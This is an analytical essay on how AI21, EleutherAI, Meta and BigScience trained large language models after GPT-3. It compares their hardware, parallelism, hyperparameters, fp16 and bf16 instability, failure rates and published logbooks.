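Lieber and colleagues discuss training stability only in a footnote to the white paper. They write that training on more than 800 GPUs "over many months" brought problems that smaller models do not have, including numerical overflows, "null attention heads" (presumably heads that had stopped contributing anything), hardware failures and the need for rigorous checkpointing. They also had to write their own solutions for splitting the model and the data, on top of packages such as DeepSpeed. They omit the details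 as beyond the paper's scope.

At the speed of Nvidia's benchmark, 800 A100s would have finished in about six weeks, not "many months." The footnote doesn't name the type of GPU. Older chips could explain much of the difference, since 800 V100s at 30% utilization would have needed four months. Restarts and lost work could too. It is also unclear whether the months include testing before the final run.

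AI21 ran into the instability that the GPT-3 paper had not mentioned, and then documented it almost as little as OpenAI had. Its engineers could list what had gone wrong, so they evidently knew enough to have written much of it down. Instead, the next lab had to find it out again.

### GPT-NeoX-20B: volunteers with 96 chips

EleutherAI formed in July 2020 to make a public replication of GPT-3, according to *EleutherAI* (2022), the group's account of its own work. At first it relied on a Google program that gave researchers free use of TPUs. The Decoder lists three models before GPT-NeoX-20B: two GPT-Neo models of 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters in March 2021, and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J that summer.

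Google's free compute allowance was too small to replicate GPT-3. CoreWeave, a young cloud-computing company, offered EleutherAI Nvidia GPUs instead. Leahy told Shevlane that CoreWeave had no machine-learning engineers, so EleutherAI agreed to test the hardware and work out what training large models required, and could then give its model away. According to Sid Black, the lead developer, the group spent none of its own money on compute.

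The switch to GPUs required new software, GPT-NeoX, which combined Megatron-LM's way of splitting layers with DeepSpeed's pipelines and ZeRO. Black and colleagues name five people who built the training infrastructure. DeepMind had credited 23 people for Gopher's, but that was a bigger job because the model was 14 times as large and ran on more than 40 times as many chips. Still, five volunteers probably could not have written all of this software from scratch in their free time.

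EleutherAI had 12 servers with eight A100s each. After testing, it split each layer between two chips and the stack of layers into four stages, so that one copy of the model filled one server. Nvidia's rule of thumb would have split each layer among all eight chips. Both layouts keep the heaviest traffic inside the server, but EleutherAI's servers had four network cards each, half as many as those in Nvidia's supercomputer, and EleutherAI found that its own layout ran faster. At 16 bytes per parameter, an eighth of the model would have filled a 40-gigabyte chip. ZeRO's first stage divided the optimizer's data among the 12 copies, which cut this to about 12.5 gigabytes per chip.

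Each chip ran at 117 teraFLOP/s, or 37.5% of its peak. Under the published configuration, the software repeats forward passes to save memory, and the 117 teraFLOP/s figure fits the length of the run only if it counts those repeats. Without them, utilization was about 28%, close to DeepMind's 30% with Gopher, though high utilization is much easier to reach on a dozen servers than on four TPU pods.

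Black and colleagues could not practically search for good settings at full size, so they copied the batch size and Adam settings of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 and picked a learning rate between OpenAI's values for 13 and 175 billion parameters. Their paper gives this rate as 0.97 × 10⁻⁵, a misprint for the 9.7 × 10⁻⁵ in the configuration file, so anyone who copied the paper's figure would have trained at a tenth of the right rate. They admit that these settings were almost certainly not the best for their model, because its architecture, data and vocabulary all differed from GPT-3's.

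One architectural change reduced communication. In GPT-3, each layer runs attention first and then the feedforward network. EleutherAI ran the two in parallel and added their results before communicating, so each layer needed one all-reduce per pass instead of two. This change had raised speed by 15% in the code for GPT-J.

The change also introduced a mistake. Both parts were supposed to share one layer norm, an operation that rescales numbers before a layer uses them, but the code gave each part its own. By the time the team noticed, it was too late to restart the run. Small experiments later suggested that the mistake did no harm. It still shows the risk of modifying borrowed code, since the program ran without an error message and the loss showed no sign of the mistake.

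The final run took 1,830 hours, or 76 days. Scaling tests, other trials and evaluation took the equivalent of another 920 hours, or a third of the total compute. That is a remarkably small share for a group that had never trained such a large model. Stella Biderman, the project's lead scientist, later explained that the team had learned a lot from its earlier models and had spent much time talking to researchers at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. She also said that it had tested less than it should have, for lack of compute, and "probably got a bit lucky". Although EleutherAI worked in public and used public code, it still sought out people with experience, as Collins's laser builders had.

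How much compute the model took depends on what one counts. At 472 billion tokens, as the configuration implies, the usual formula gives 5.7 × 10²² FLOP, or 18% of GPT-3's. EleutherAI gives 400 billion tokens in a retrospective, which would make it 15%. The repeated forward passes raise the total to about 7.4 × 10²², and another published estimate is 9.3 × 10²², or about a third of GPT-3's. (The same estimate appears elsewhere as "roughly 3x" GPT-3's compute, which has the ratio upside down.)

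### Why EleutherAI stopped at 20 billion

EleutherAI had set out to build a model almost nine times as large as GPT-NeoX-20B. The simplest explanation for the smaller size is a shortage of chips. In announcing the model, EleutherAI (2022) described a "year-long odyssey" of delayed deliveries, technical trouble and "aggressively boring debugging", and blamed the delays on the worldwide chip shortage.

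The arithmetic supports this. One copy of GPT-3 in training fills 70 A100s of the kind EleutherAI had, before any activations, so the 96 chips could barely have held a single copy. At 117 teraFLOP/s per chip, with repeated forward passes, the run would have taken

8 × 175 billion × 300 billion / (96 × 1.17 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 3.7 × 10⁷ seconds,

or 14 months without a failure. Black said that the group probably could have replicated GPT-3 if CoreWeave had offered more GPUs. Later he was more cautious, and put the chance that the team had the necessary skills at 40 to 50%. Even its lead developer, then, did not think that chips were certainly all it lacked.

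The other possible explanation is that EleutherAI held back to avoid speeding up a race between AI developers. Leahy had called OpenAI's demonstration of scaling dangerous, and Black and colleagues also discuss this risk at length. They defend their release partly by arguing that the most aggressive developers already had stronger models and would gain little from this one. They stress that this argument depends on the circumstances, which suggests they might refuse to release a larger model.

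But this shows only that the group was concerned about a race, not that it stopped because of one. By February 2022 several companies had models at least as large as GPT-3, so much of the same defence would have applied to a 175-billion-parameter model too. Black's remark about GPUs also suggests that the group would have trained a larger model if it could. The shortage of compute is enough to explain why it stopped where it did, whatever its members thought about the risks.

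### What the developers thought of the tools

Black found Megatron-LM and DeepSpeed frustrating and time-consuming to use and extend, but he called Megatron-LM "really fast" and was glad to have had both.

EleutherAI's documentation gives some idea of the frustration. The group had to maintain a modified copy of DeepSpeed, called DeeperSpeed, and warns in its installation instructions that it could break other programs that rely on the original. EleutherAI also notes that ZeRO's first stage worked with the rest of GPT-NeoX, but that users had to turn off pipeline parallelism to use the second. The papers on these methods showed each one working on its own or in its creators' preferred combination. A lab could learn which other combinations failed only by trying them or from someone who had.

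AI21's footnote also supports this, since its engineers had to add their own solutions to the packages. Black and colleagues are more optimistic. They write that the most important knowledge for advancing such models was that scaling them was possible at all. They cite the many groups that had built their own models as evidence that the implementation was "very fungible".

This claim should be discounted a little. It appears in an argument for releasing the model, which is stronger if the code and engineering seem easy to replace. It also counts only the groups that succeeded, because a lab that tried and failed had little reason to publish. EleutherAI's own evidence stops at 20 billion parameters, a size at which one copy of the model still fits in one server. AI21's experience, mentioned only in a footnote, is the better guide for models above 100 billion parameters.

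Black and colleagues have a stronger case on the software alone. A start-up and a volunteer group both built working systems from code that others had written. EleutherAI then published its version of the code, along with the weights, checkpoints from every 1,000 steps and the full configuration. The configuration even includes, in five lines, the loss-scaling settings that OpenAI had left out. For example, the scaling factor starts at 2¹², and the software waits for 1,000 steps without an overflow before raising it. Later users of EleutherAI's library, *GPT-NeoX*, could start from the settings of a completed run. According to the library's documentation, they include researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, Stability AI and Carnegie Mellon University.

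## OPT-175B: Meta's deliberate copy of GPT-3

Meta, Facebook's parent company, set out to copy GPT-3, while AI21 Labs and EleutherAI had adapted its design to their own needs. In May 2022 Meta released OPT-175B, which has as many parameters, layers and attention heads as GPT-3 and was trained on as many tokens. Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) write in *OPT* that they aimed to replicate the performance and sizes of GPT-3 and its smaller versions. They had OpenAI's recipe, Nvidia's open code and about a thousand A100 GPUs. They also published the engineers' 114-page logbook, whereas AI21 had covered its troubles in a footnote.

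Susan Zhang, the first author, described the project in a talk in December 2022. Teague's notes on the talk, in *Has It Trained Yet?* (2022), are unofficial and contain at least one slip (300 million training tokens instead of 300 billion), but they broadly match the paper where the two overlap. According to the notes, five engineers had the chips for three months. They calculated that training would take 33 days, which left about two months to design and tune the model.

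Several OPT researchers also worked on a separate Meta project, which the company published in December 2021, during the OPT training run. That project produced dense models of up to 13 billion parameters and sparse models of up to 1.1 trillion. Meta therefore probably had software for training across many chips when the OPT team began, but the project's dense models were all far smaller than GPT-3.

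### Borrowed settings, borrowed code

| Setting | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Layers, width, heads | 96, 12,288, 96 | the same |
| Adam's β1 and β2 | 0.9, 0.95 | the same |
| Weight decay | 0.1 | the same |
| Gradient clipping | 1.0 | 1.0, later 0.3 |
| Batch size | rises to 3.2 million tokens | 2 million tokens throughout |
| Peak learning rate | 0.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Warmup | 375 million tokens | 2,000 steps, or about 4 billion tokens |
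| Decay of the learning rate | cosine, to a tenth of the peak | linear, to a tenth of the peak, with many changes by hand |

Zhang and colleagues write that they largely followed Brown and colleagues, partly to reduce the risk of instability. Meta followed the GPT-3 paper even more closely for the smaller OPT models, using OpenAI's peak learning rate for all six smaller sizes that the two series share.

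The initial values came from Nvidia. Zhang and colleagues refer to a script for a 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 in the Megatron-LM repository, so at least one follower did have a ready-made script of this kind. They drew the starting parameters from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.006. The rule that Smith and colleagues published in January 2022, just as Meta's run ended, gives almost the same value for a model this wide:

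√(1/(3 × 12,288)) ≈ 0.0052.

The output matrices of attention and the feedforward network need smaller starting values. In each layer, attention and the feedforward network both add their output to a running total, so a model with 96 layers makes 192 additions. To keep the total from growing too large, the software divides the standard deviation of these matrices' starting values by √192, or about 14. Nvidia and Microsoft's own run had failed when the starting values were too widely spread, but Meta could copy values that worked.

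Meta split the model across chips by combining Megatron-LM's tensor parallelism with Meta's own Fully Sharded Data Parallel (FSDP), which works much like ZeRO stage 3. It did not use pipeline parallelism. Nvidia's engineers had suggested that such a combination might be faster than ZeRO alone, and Meta's run supports this. Each of Meta's 992 A100s reached up to 147 teraFLOP/s, compared with 140 in Nvidia's benchmark of GPT-3, which used pipeline parallelism on 1,024 A100s.

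Meta AI's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* (2022) reports that OPT-175B trained 17% faster than Nvidia's published speed. That figure matches a comparison with Megatron-Turing NLG, which ran at 126 teraFLOP/s but was three times as large as OPT-175B. Compared with the GPT-3 benchmark, OPT-175B was 5% faster.

Zhang and colleagues also describe a small precaution for training in fp16. To average the gradients from N chips, the software adds them up and divides by N. If it divides first, small entries can round to zero, and if it divides last, the sum can overflow. Meta's software instead divides by √N twice, so with 900 chips it divides by 30 each time. The GPT-3 paper doesn't mention this trick, though it takes only a sentence to explain.

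Meta could not copy GPT-3's training text, because OpenAI had not released it. Instead, Meta combined parts of the Pile, a large set of Reddit conversations and collections it had used for an earlier model. After duplicates were removed, the text came to 180 billion tokens, so training on 300 billion tokens meant going through it about 1.7 times. Tests with a model of only 1.3 billion parameters were enough to find one source of instability, parts of the Pile that made the gradient spike, and Meta left those parts out.

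### Ten false starts

The engineers abandoned about ten attempts in the first month. According to Teague's notes, they started with settings from other work at their own lab rather than OpenAI's. They then tried lower weight decay, different gradient clipping and settings closer to those in the GPT-3 paper, and often returned to an earlier configuration when a change did not help. A bug in the tensor parallelism code caused some of the problems.

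This is some of the most direct evidence of how useful the published recipe was. Meta had experienced people and settings from its own lab, but it still ended up with OpenAI's values for Adam, weight decay and the initial gradient clipping. Copying those values on the first day might have saved the team part of the month. The team would still have had to find the fault in the code, and the notes don't show how long each problem took.

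### Two months of restarts

The first full attempt, which the team called run 11, began on 5 November 2021. The engineers soon had to stop and restart it several times. In the feedforward network, they replaced the GeLU function with the simpler ReLU, which turns every negative number into zero. They also replaced the fixed signals that mark each token's position with ones that the model learns, as GPT-2 does. Machines kept failing, and the team realized it needed a few spare GPUs to swap in.

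The instability continued in run 12. Zhang and colleagues noticed that three things tended to happen together:

- the loss diverged;
- the loss-scaling factor fell towards zero;
- the activations in the model's last layer suddenly grew.

When the factor falls below 1, the software shrinks the gradient instead of enlarging it, because some entries would overflow even at their original size.

The engineers turned this observation into a rule for restarting. They chose a checkpoint where the factor was still at least 1 and after which the activations shrank instead of growing without limit. They then lowered the learning rate and continued from there, which let the run recover. The rule is easy to write down, and a lab that knew it could have avoided some restarts from checkpoints that were already going bad.

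Early in training, Meta also cut the gradient-clipping limit from 1.0 to 0.3, which helped. DeepMind had used a limit of 0.25 for Gopher in 2020 but did not publish this until December 2021, when Meta's run was well under way, so Meta probably had to find the fix itself.

Other changes had mixed results. The engineers briefly replaced Adam with plain stochastic gradient descent, which moves each parameter in proportion to its current gradient alone, but switched back when progress soon stalled. Resetting the loss-scaling factor let the run recover from some divergences but not others. Moving to a newer version of Megatron-LM mid-run limited the growth of the activations and sped up training. Zhang and colleagues don't say what in the new version was responsible, but open code evidently helped with stability as well as speed. A lab that had written its own software could not have gotten the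 improvement by updating.

The team decided most of these changes through debate, without a formal programme of experiments. Zhang told the audience that the hardest problems came with scale and were often difficult to reproduce in smaller models. The paper's credits list ten people who trained and monitored OPT-175B, twice the number originally assigned to the project.

The choice of fp16 was an oversight, according to Teague's notes. OpenAI had no real alternative on its V100s, but Meta's A100s supported bf16, which would have required no scaling factor that could collapse. The growing activations might still have caused trouble. PaLM's loss spiked about 20 times even though Google trained it in bf16.

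### Was the learning rate too high?

OPT-175B's peak learning rate was 1.2 × 10⁻⁴, twice GPT-3's and the same as OpenAI had used for a model with 6.7 billion parameters. In Meta's own series, the peak fell from 6 × 10⁻⁴ for the smallest model to 0.8 × 10⁻⁴ for the one with 66 billion parameters, then rose for OPT-175B, the largest.

Zhang and colleagues explain that they changed batch sizes mostly to use the chips more efficiently. They give no reason for the higher learning rate, and the smaller batch does not supply one. A smaller batch gives a noisier estimate of the gradient, which usually calls for smaller steps. With twice the learning rate and five-eighths of the batch, the optimizer could move the parameters about

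2 / 0.625 = 3.2

times as far for each token of text as OpenAI's could at its peak. OPT-175B also reached its peak in 2,000 steps. GPT-3 probably took between 2,900 and 5,300.

So the learning rate probably contributed to the divergences. Smith and colleagues had found that higher rates made their run less stable, and the OPT team's standard remedy was to lower the rate. But lowering the rate can stabilize a run whatever the original cause, so the remedy's success is weak evidence that the rate was at fault. There is also some evidence against this explanation, because Meta's 66-billion-parameter model had a peak rate one-third lower, yet Teague's notes describe it as even more unstable than the 175-billion-parameter model.

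A second full run at OpenAI's rate could have settled the question, but it would have cost as much as the first. *A Theory on Adam Instability in Large-Scale Machine Learning* (2023), by Molybog, Albert and colleagues, several of whom had worked on OPT, later attributed divergences of this kind to Adam itself.

### 33 days of computing in two months

Nvidia's formula for training time, which includes the repeated forward passes, gives

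8 × 300 billion × 175 billion / (992 × 1.47 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 2.9 million seconds,

or 33 days, as the team had planned. The run took almost twice as long. Published figures for the delay differ, partly because their authors count the computing differently and partly because they start the clock on different days.

*Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures*, a survey from 2024, gives the largest estimate of the loss. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024) puts the ideal time at about 25 days and the actual time at about 57, so that failures wasted 56% of the run. The 25 days follow from the usual 6 operations per parameter and token, without the repeated forward passes. But Meta put the total for the run at 4.3 × 10²³ operations, which fits a count of 8 and not one of 6. The chips' 147 teraFLOP/s must therefore include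 the repeated work, and 33 days is the better estimate. (Without the repeats, utilization was about 35%, almost the same as in Nvidia's benchmark.)

The run actually took 62 days, from 5 November 2021 to 6 January 2022. Zhang has given the length as 56 days, which would put the start at 11 November, so she probably left out the first attempt, run 11, and counted from the start of run 12.

| Counted from | Days elapsed | Days of computing needed | Days lost | Share lost |
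|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 November | 62 | 33 | 29 | 46% |
| 11 November | 56 | 33 | 23 | 41% |

Meta therefore lost between three and four weeks on about a thousand chips. The chips spent some of this time repeating work. After each restart, they reran the steps since the last checkpoint, and after a divergence the engineers went back further. The chips also ran at "up to" 147 teraFLOP/s, so their average speed was lower. At an average of 135 teraFLOP/s, the computing alone would have taken 36 days, and slower running would account for three of the lost days.

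Hardware failures caused most of the counted restarts. Zhang and colleagues report that these failures led to at least 35 manual restarts and the replacement of more than 100 machines. From the difference between those figures, they estimate at least 70 more automatic restarts. Together, that is about two hardware restarts a day. The 992 GPUs filled 124 eight-GPU servers, so Meta replaced almost as many machines as it was using at any one time, though it may have replaced some more than once. In one two-week period, the survey counts over 40 interruptions from hardware, infrastructure and other outside causes.

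The split of the lost days between broken machines and numerical instability is less clear. If hardware restarts accounted for all 23 days lost after 11 November, each would have taken about five hours on average. A manual restart could take that long, since the engineers had to pause the run and test the machines to find the faulty ones, but an automatic restart should have been much quicker. Numerical instability may therefore explain a substantial part of the lost time, but Zhang and colleagues don't report how often the run diverged or how many steps the team had to repeat as a result.

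Meta was also renting the chips from Microsoft's cloud service, and Zhang said that the team had no access to parts of the hardware and software. Google and DeepMind did not have this problem. Some of Meta's trouble was probably specific to this cluster. The survey describes another project with over 1,000 A100s that had a failure only every one to two days.

Later runs lost much less time to failures. In 2024 Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, and *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports 419 unexpected interruptions over 54 days, or almost eight a day. More than 90% of the time still went to useful training, because software handled most of the recovery. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a system that monitored communication between GPUs and automatically stopped operations that stalled. The cluster was also more reliable for its size, with one unexpected interruption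 for about every 2,100 days of GPU time, compared with one hardware restart for about every 530 in the OPT run.

So a large part of the 23 to 29 days was due to inexperience with clusters of this size, and better tools and hardware could eliminate that time. Neither the GPT-3 paper nor the open code of 2021 helped much with this.

Zhang and colleagues estimate that tests, smaller models and downtime brought the project's total carbon footprint to roughly twice that of the final run. EleutherAI had used about a third of its compute for GPT-NeoX-20B on work other than the final run.

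### How close was the copy?

OPT-175B performed much like GPT-3 when the prompt contained no worked examples. Zhang and colleagues tested it on 16 standard tasks with OpenAI's prompts and setup. They report that it scored roughly the same as GPT-3 on ten tasks and worse on three. The other three tasks had such small test sets that scores for both families of models rose and fell unpredictably with model size. The average across 14 tasks followed GPT-3's.

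Meta's researchers left two tasks out of that average because each seemed to favour one of the two model families. On one of them, a reading test called MultiRC, they could not reproduce OpenAI's published score even when they ran GPT-3 itself through the API. Some of the apparent differences between the models may therefore come from how each lab ran its tests.

OPT-175B looks like a weaker copy of GPT-3 when the prompt includes worked examples. Zhang and colleagues call the averages similar in their text, but write in a chart caption that OPT "lags behind GPT-3 models". This shortfall matters because learning a task from a few examples was the ability that had made GPT-3 famous. The results also vary widely by task.

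OPT-175B was better than GPT-3 at recognizing hate speech, but it also produced toxic text more often. Zhang and colleagues suspect the cause was the unmoderated Reddit conversations in its training text. They also warn that they may not have tested the original GPT-3, because OpenAI may have added safety controls to the version available through its API.

It is debatable whether OPT-175B successfully replicated GPT-3. It matches GPT-3 almost exactly in size, token count and compute, and no earlier follower had come as close to GPT-3's architecture. Its weaker results with worked examples could come from the training text, the repeated divergences during training or changes such as ReLU, and Meta's tests cannot separate these causes. Still, a lab could copy nearly every number OpenAI had published and end up with a somewhat different model.

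### Why Meta published the log

One reason Meta gave for releasing the models was that researchers outside a few rich companies could use large language models only through paid APIs, if at all, which made it hard to study how they work or why they produce biased and toxic text. Meta also argued that sharing one model would save other labs the energy of training their own. It published the smaller models openly and offered OPT-175B on request for non-commercial research. Meta AI's *Applications of Meta’s OPT-175B* (2022) reports that by late July 2022, more than 4,500 people and institutions had asked for access and Meta had approved 668.

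Zhang and colleagues released the logbook to show how much computing and human effort such a run takes when machines fail and the loss diverges, since the usual estimates assume that neither happens. They also wanted to show how they had made their improvised decisions, so that later teams could make better ones. They suspect that most labs leave such details out because testing each change properly would take a great deal of extra compute. In its July announcement, Meta AI said it hoped newcomers would find details in the logbook that are "not easily captured in published papers".

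ML Engineering's *Resources* (2024), an online guide to training large models, lists OPT's logbook among six public ones and calls them one of the best sources on training instability and choosing hyperparameters. BigScience, an open research collaboration, kept an earlier public chronicle of its experiments in 2021.

Much of what the OPT team learned was knowledge that OpenAI could have published in 2020 but did not, such as how to set the clipping limit, when to distrust a checkpoint and how many spare machines to keep. A later lab could read about these remedies in an afternoon but would find it harder to learn which ones had worked, because the OPT engineers often made several changes within a few days and never reran the same stretch of training with only one of those changes.

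## BLOOM: failed trial runs before a stable 176-billion-parameter model

In November 2021, while Meta's engineers were restarting OPT-175B, BigScience was struggling to keep a 104-billion-parameter model from diverging, and it kept a public record of its attempts. BigScience is a group started by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. It trained on Jean Zay, a supercomputer that the French agency GENCI owns and the national computing centre IDRIS runs. In 2022 it used the same machine to train BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model that handles 46 human languages and 13 programming languages. BLOOM's training went much more smoothly than OPT-175B's.

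BigScience used Megatron-DeepSpeed, Microsoft's combination of the two open libraries. According to the project's paper, *BLOOM* (2022), Megatron-LM provided the transformer and tensor parallelism, and DeepSpeed provided the pipeline and the first stage of ZeRO.

### A trial model that nobody meant to finish

The engineers started the 104-billion-parameter model to find out what goes wrong at that size. An earlier 13-billion-parameter model had been of limited use because its loss spiked often but always recovered quickly. According to the trial's specification, *tr8-104B-wide*, the engineers expected either a very deep network or a very wide one to be unstable, and chose a wide one. The model had 32 layers with a width of 16,384, compared with GPT-3's 96 layers and width of 12,288. One copy used 128 of Jean Zay's V100 GPUs.

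Most of the settings matched GPT-3's, including the peak learning rate, weight decay and gradient clipping, but the engineers left Adam's β2 at the usual 0.999.

BigScience's *tr8-104B-logs* (2021) date from 24 September at the latest to 30 November. Sometimes the loss spiked, started to recover and then diverged. At other times it drifted upwards without any spike. Restarts bought a little progress before the next divergence. The engineers tried at least ten remedies:

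| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Starting parameters closer to zero | a large improvement |
| Extra normalization layer after the embeddings | fewer spikes that the run could not recover from |
| Half the learning rate | some progress, then a huge spike at step 11,500 that took about 2,000 steps to recover |
| Going back to a checkpoint and skipping some text | a way to continue without starting over |
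| β2 lowered to 0.95 | faster training, but no cure |
| New random seed | the trouble usually moved elsewhere |
| Different ratio of width to depth | no cure |
| Longer warmup | no cure |
| Short sequences first, longer ones later | no cure |
| Rearranged arithmetic in attention | no cure |

The last six come from a list of failed remedies in *lessons learned*, the project's summary of its findings.

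The problem with the starting parameters came partly from the open code. By default, Megatron-LM drew them from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.02. *Avoiding, Recovering From and Understanding Instabilities*, a chapter of a training handbook by the project's engineers, explains that the runs could not get past the first few thousand steps until the team realized this value was far too large. They used a formula from an older paper on transformers to choose about 0.006 for a later version of the model with a width of 11,600. Meta was using the same value at about the same time and had found it in Nvidia's example script for GPT-3, so Nvidia's repository came to contain a value that would have worked as well as the default that held BigScience back.

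The results for β2 show a limit to how much the GPT-3 paper could help others replicate the model. BigScience could have copied OpenAI's value of 0.95 from the start, but that value did not stabilize the 104-billion-parameter model, and neither did changes to weight decay and gradient clipping.

### How a narrow range breaks a run

The engineers came to suspect fp16, the only 16-bit format that the V100 supports. The largest value fp16 can represent is 65,504, and intermediate values in attention can exceed that even when the final result would be small.

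To decide how much one token should draw on another, each attention head compares two lists of numbers, a query and a key. It multiplies them entry by entry, adds up the products, and divides the sum by the square root of the list's length. The trial model originally had 32 heads, so each list had 16,384 / 32 = 512 entries. Suppose every entry is 12. The sum is

512 × 12 × 12 = 73,728,

which is too large for fp16. If the software stores this sum before dividing, it stores infinity. Dividing by √512, or about 22.6, would have given about 3,260, which fits easily, but the division comes too late. GPT-3's heads are only 128 wide, so the same entries would add up to 18,432 and cause no trouble.

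Attention then turns these scores into weights that add up to 1. If a score is infinite, this calculation has no valid answer, and the chip returns NaN ("not a number"). Any arithmetic with NaN produces NaN, so it spreads to the loss and then to the gradient. The software detects the faulty gradient, skips the update and lowers the loss-scaling factor.

But lowering the factor cannot help here, because the overflow happened during the forward pass and loss scaling is applied only afterwards. The skipped update also leaves the parameters unchanged, so the next batch may well overflow too. If this continues, the factor collapses and the model stops learning.

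The researcher Corby Rosset proposed scaling down the queries and keys before multiplying them. Dividing each by the square root of 22.6, about 4.8, turns every 12 into roughly 2.5 and keeps the sum from rising above 3,260. The final answer is mathematically the same. The model still diverged with this change, listed in the table as rearranged arithmetic, so overflow at this point cannot have been the whole problem.

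In bf16, the sum of 73,728 is nowhere near the limit of 3.4 × 10³⁸. Hugging Face's *The Technology Behind BLOOM Training* makes the same point by multiplying 10,000 by 10,000, which bf16 handles easily. (Its example of an overflow in fp16, 255 × 255, is slightly off, because 65,025 still fits. The first whole number whose square overflows is 256.)

### Was fp16 really to blame?

Hugging Face calls the 104-billion-parameter model "a complete failure" and concludes that training very large models in fp16 is "a no-no". The teams behind Megatron-LM and DeepSpeed gave BigScience the same advice after training their 530-billion-parameter model. *BLOOM* presents fp16 only as a hypothesized cause of the instability in the trial runs, but reports that bf16 solved the problem.

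BigScience changed several things at once between the trial model and BLOOM, so it is impossible to tell how much each contributed to BLOOM's stability. Bekman and Foreman (2024), in *Understanding Training Loss Patterns*, name two likely obstacles for the trial model: fp16 and training text with "a lot of garbage in it". Stas Bekman was one of the Hugging Face engineers who worked on both models. For BLOOM, the team switched to bf16, cleaned the data much more thoroughly, used even smaller starting values and kept the extra normalization layer. Nobody trained a 176-billion-parameter model with only one of these changes.

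The data explanation is plausible. The trial model reused most of the setup from the 13-billion-parameter model, which was trained on OSCAR, a filtered collection of web pages. Le Scao, Wang and colleagues (2022) found in *What Language Model to Train if You Have One Million GPU Hours?* that small models trained on OSCAR did clearly worse than those trained on either of two alternatives. Their 13-billion-parameter model also did worse than an OpenAI model that they took to be half its size, and they blamed the quality of OSCAR's English text.

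Poor text can weaken a model, and a later experiment suggests that it can also make training unstable. In *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence*, Zhang, Garg and colleagues (2026) added random tokens to clean text and trained each model with 20 different random seeds. None of the runs on clean text diverged, but with 5% noise, 15% of the runs of a 35-layer, 2.5-billion-parameter model did. Depth mattered much more than width, however, and BigScience had deliberately started with a wide, shallow model. The noise was also artificial, and the most harmful version used only five different tokens. The experiment therefore shows that bad data can cause divergence, but not that it did so in BigScience's runs.

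Labs were also able to train models of this size in 16 bits without bf16. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on V100s, and Meta finished OPT-175B in fp16, though with great difficulty. BigScience trained the five smaller BLOOM models, with up to 7.1 billion parameters, in fp16. OpenAI may have known enough about loss scaling to save the trial model, but it hadn't published what it knew. The A100 made most of that knowledge unnecessary because training in bf16 doesn't require a scaling factor.

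### Making bf16 work

Besides the new chips, BLOOM needed an optimizer that worked with both bf16 and ZeRO. Olatunji Ruwase of Microsoft's DeepSpeed team wrote one, called BF16Optimizer, shortly before training began.

The main purpose of Ruwase's optimizer was to avoid bf16's coarse rounding when adding up the gradients from a pipeline's microbatches. BLOOM's full batch came to 128 microbatches per copy of the model, so near the end of the batch a typical new gradient was less than 1% of the running total. Neighbouring values in bf16 are up to 0.8% apart, so rounding would have distorted many of these additions and lost the smallest ones entirely. The optimizer keeps the running total in fp32 instead.

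Megatron-LM had a bf16 optimizer, but it did not work with ZeRO. According to BigScience's *tr11 176B ML*, the specification for the main run, the team used an experimental branch of DeepSpeed that Microsoft had not yet merged into the main version. The team also needed a test release of PyTorch, because the then-current version could not send bf16 data between chips.

Hugging Face describes the two months before training as the hardest part of the project. The team got its A100s at the last moment and for a limited time, so it had to debug the new optimizer while preparing the run. Other faults were absent from small tests and appeared only when the team used all 48 servers. The software froze unless the engineers made it wait for each operation on a chip to finish before launching the next, which should have slowed training a great deal but had only a tiny effect. They also had to divide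 the optimizer's parameters into smaller groups to prevent another freeze.

Because the chips arrived late, it is hard to say how much the failed trials delayed BLOOM. The trials ended in November, and the main run started on 11 March 2022. BigScience probably could not have started that run much earlier even if the trial model had trained perfectly, so the failure mainly used up staff time and V100 time.

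### One spike in almost four months

| | BLOOM |
|---|---|
| Layers, width, heads | 70, 14,336, 112 |
| Training tokens | 366 billion |
| Compute | 3.9 × 10²³ FLOP, or 1.2 times GPT-3's |
| Chips | 384 A100s in 48 servers, with 32 more in reserve |
| Layout | 4 chips per layer, 12 pipeline stages, 8 copies |
| Speed per chip | about 150 teraFLOP/s, including repeated forward passes |
| Chip time | 1.08 million hours |

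BLOOM's training recipe stays close to GPT-3's, with the same learning rate, warmup, weight decay, gradient clipping and, this time, β2. A formula that Smith and colleagues published in January 2022 sets the standard deviation of the initial weights, which is 0.0048 for a model of BLOOM's width.

BLOOM's large vocabulary, needed to cover so many languages, made the layout harder to balance. The table of vectors for its 250,680 tokens has 3.6 billion parameters, while a normal layer has 2.5 billion. The engineers counted the table as a layer at each end of the pipeline, which made 72 layers, or six for each of the 12 stages. Otherwise, the chips at both ends would have held many more parameters than the others.

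They also had to give up one detail of OpenAI's recipe. GPT-3's batches started at about 32,000 tokens, which is 16 sequences. Split among BLOOM's eight copies, with two sequences in a microbatch, that leaves one microbatch per copy. By Nvidia's formula, each chip would then be idle for

(12 − 1)/1 = 11

times as long as it worked. In a test, chips ran at only 8 teraFLOP/s. The team started with 192 sequences instead, one to a microbatch, and reached 73. OpenAI's schedule was easy to copy but did not suit this pipeline.

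Once the batch reached full size, BLOOM's chips ran at about 48% of their peak speed. Not counting the repeated forward passes, the figure is 36%, about the same as in Meta's run and Nvidia's benchmark.

BLOOM's training was much steadier than that of Meta's OPT-175B. The loss spiked once and recovered within 200 steps. The first pass through the text, 325 billion tokens, took 109 days. At the full-batch speed of 104.7 seconds per step, it would have taken 94 days, so BigScience lost about 14% of the time, compared with 41% to 46% for OPT-175B. Some of that 14% came from slower training at the beginning, when batches were small.

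GPUs failed once or twice a week. The software saved a checkpoint every three hours, so an hour and a half of training was lost per failure on average, and one to two days in total. BigScience had about one failure every 1,300 to 2,700 GPU-days, while Meta's rented cluster had one hardware restart about every 530 GPU-days, so BigScience's advantage was partly better hardware. A PyTorch bug and full disks caused several stops of 5 to 10 hours.

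One person could usually watch the run alone, but the scheduling software let only the person who had started a job stop it. The engineers therefore had the training program check for a particular file before every step. Anyone on the team could create that file to make the program save a checkpoint and quit.

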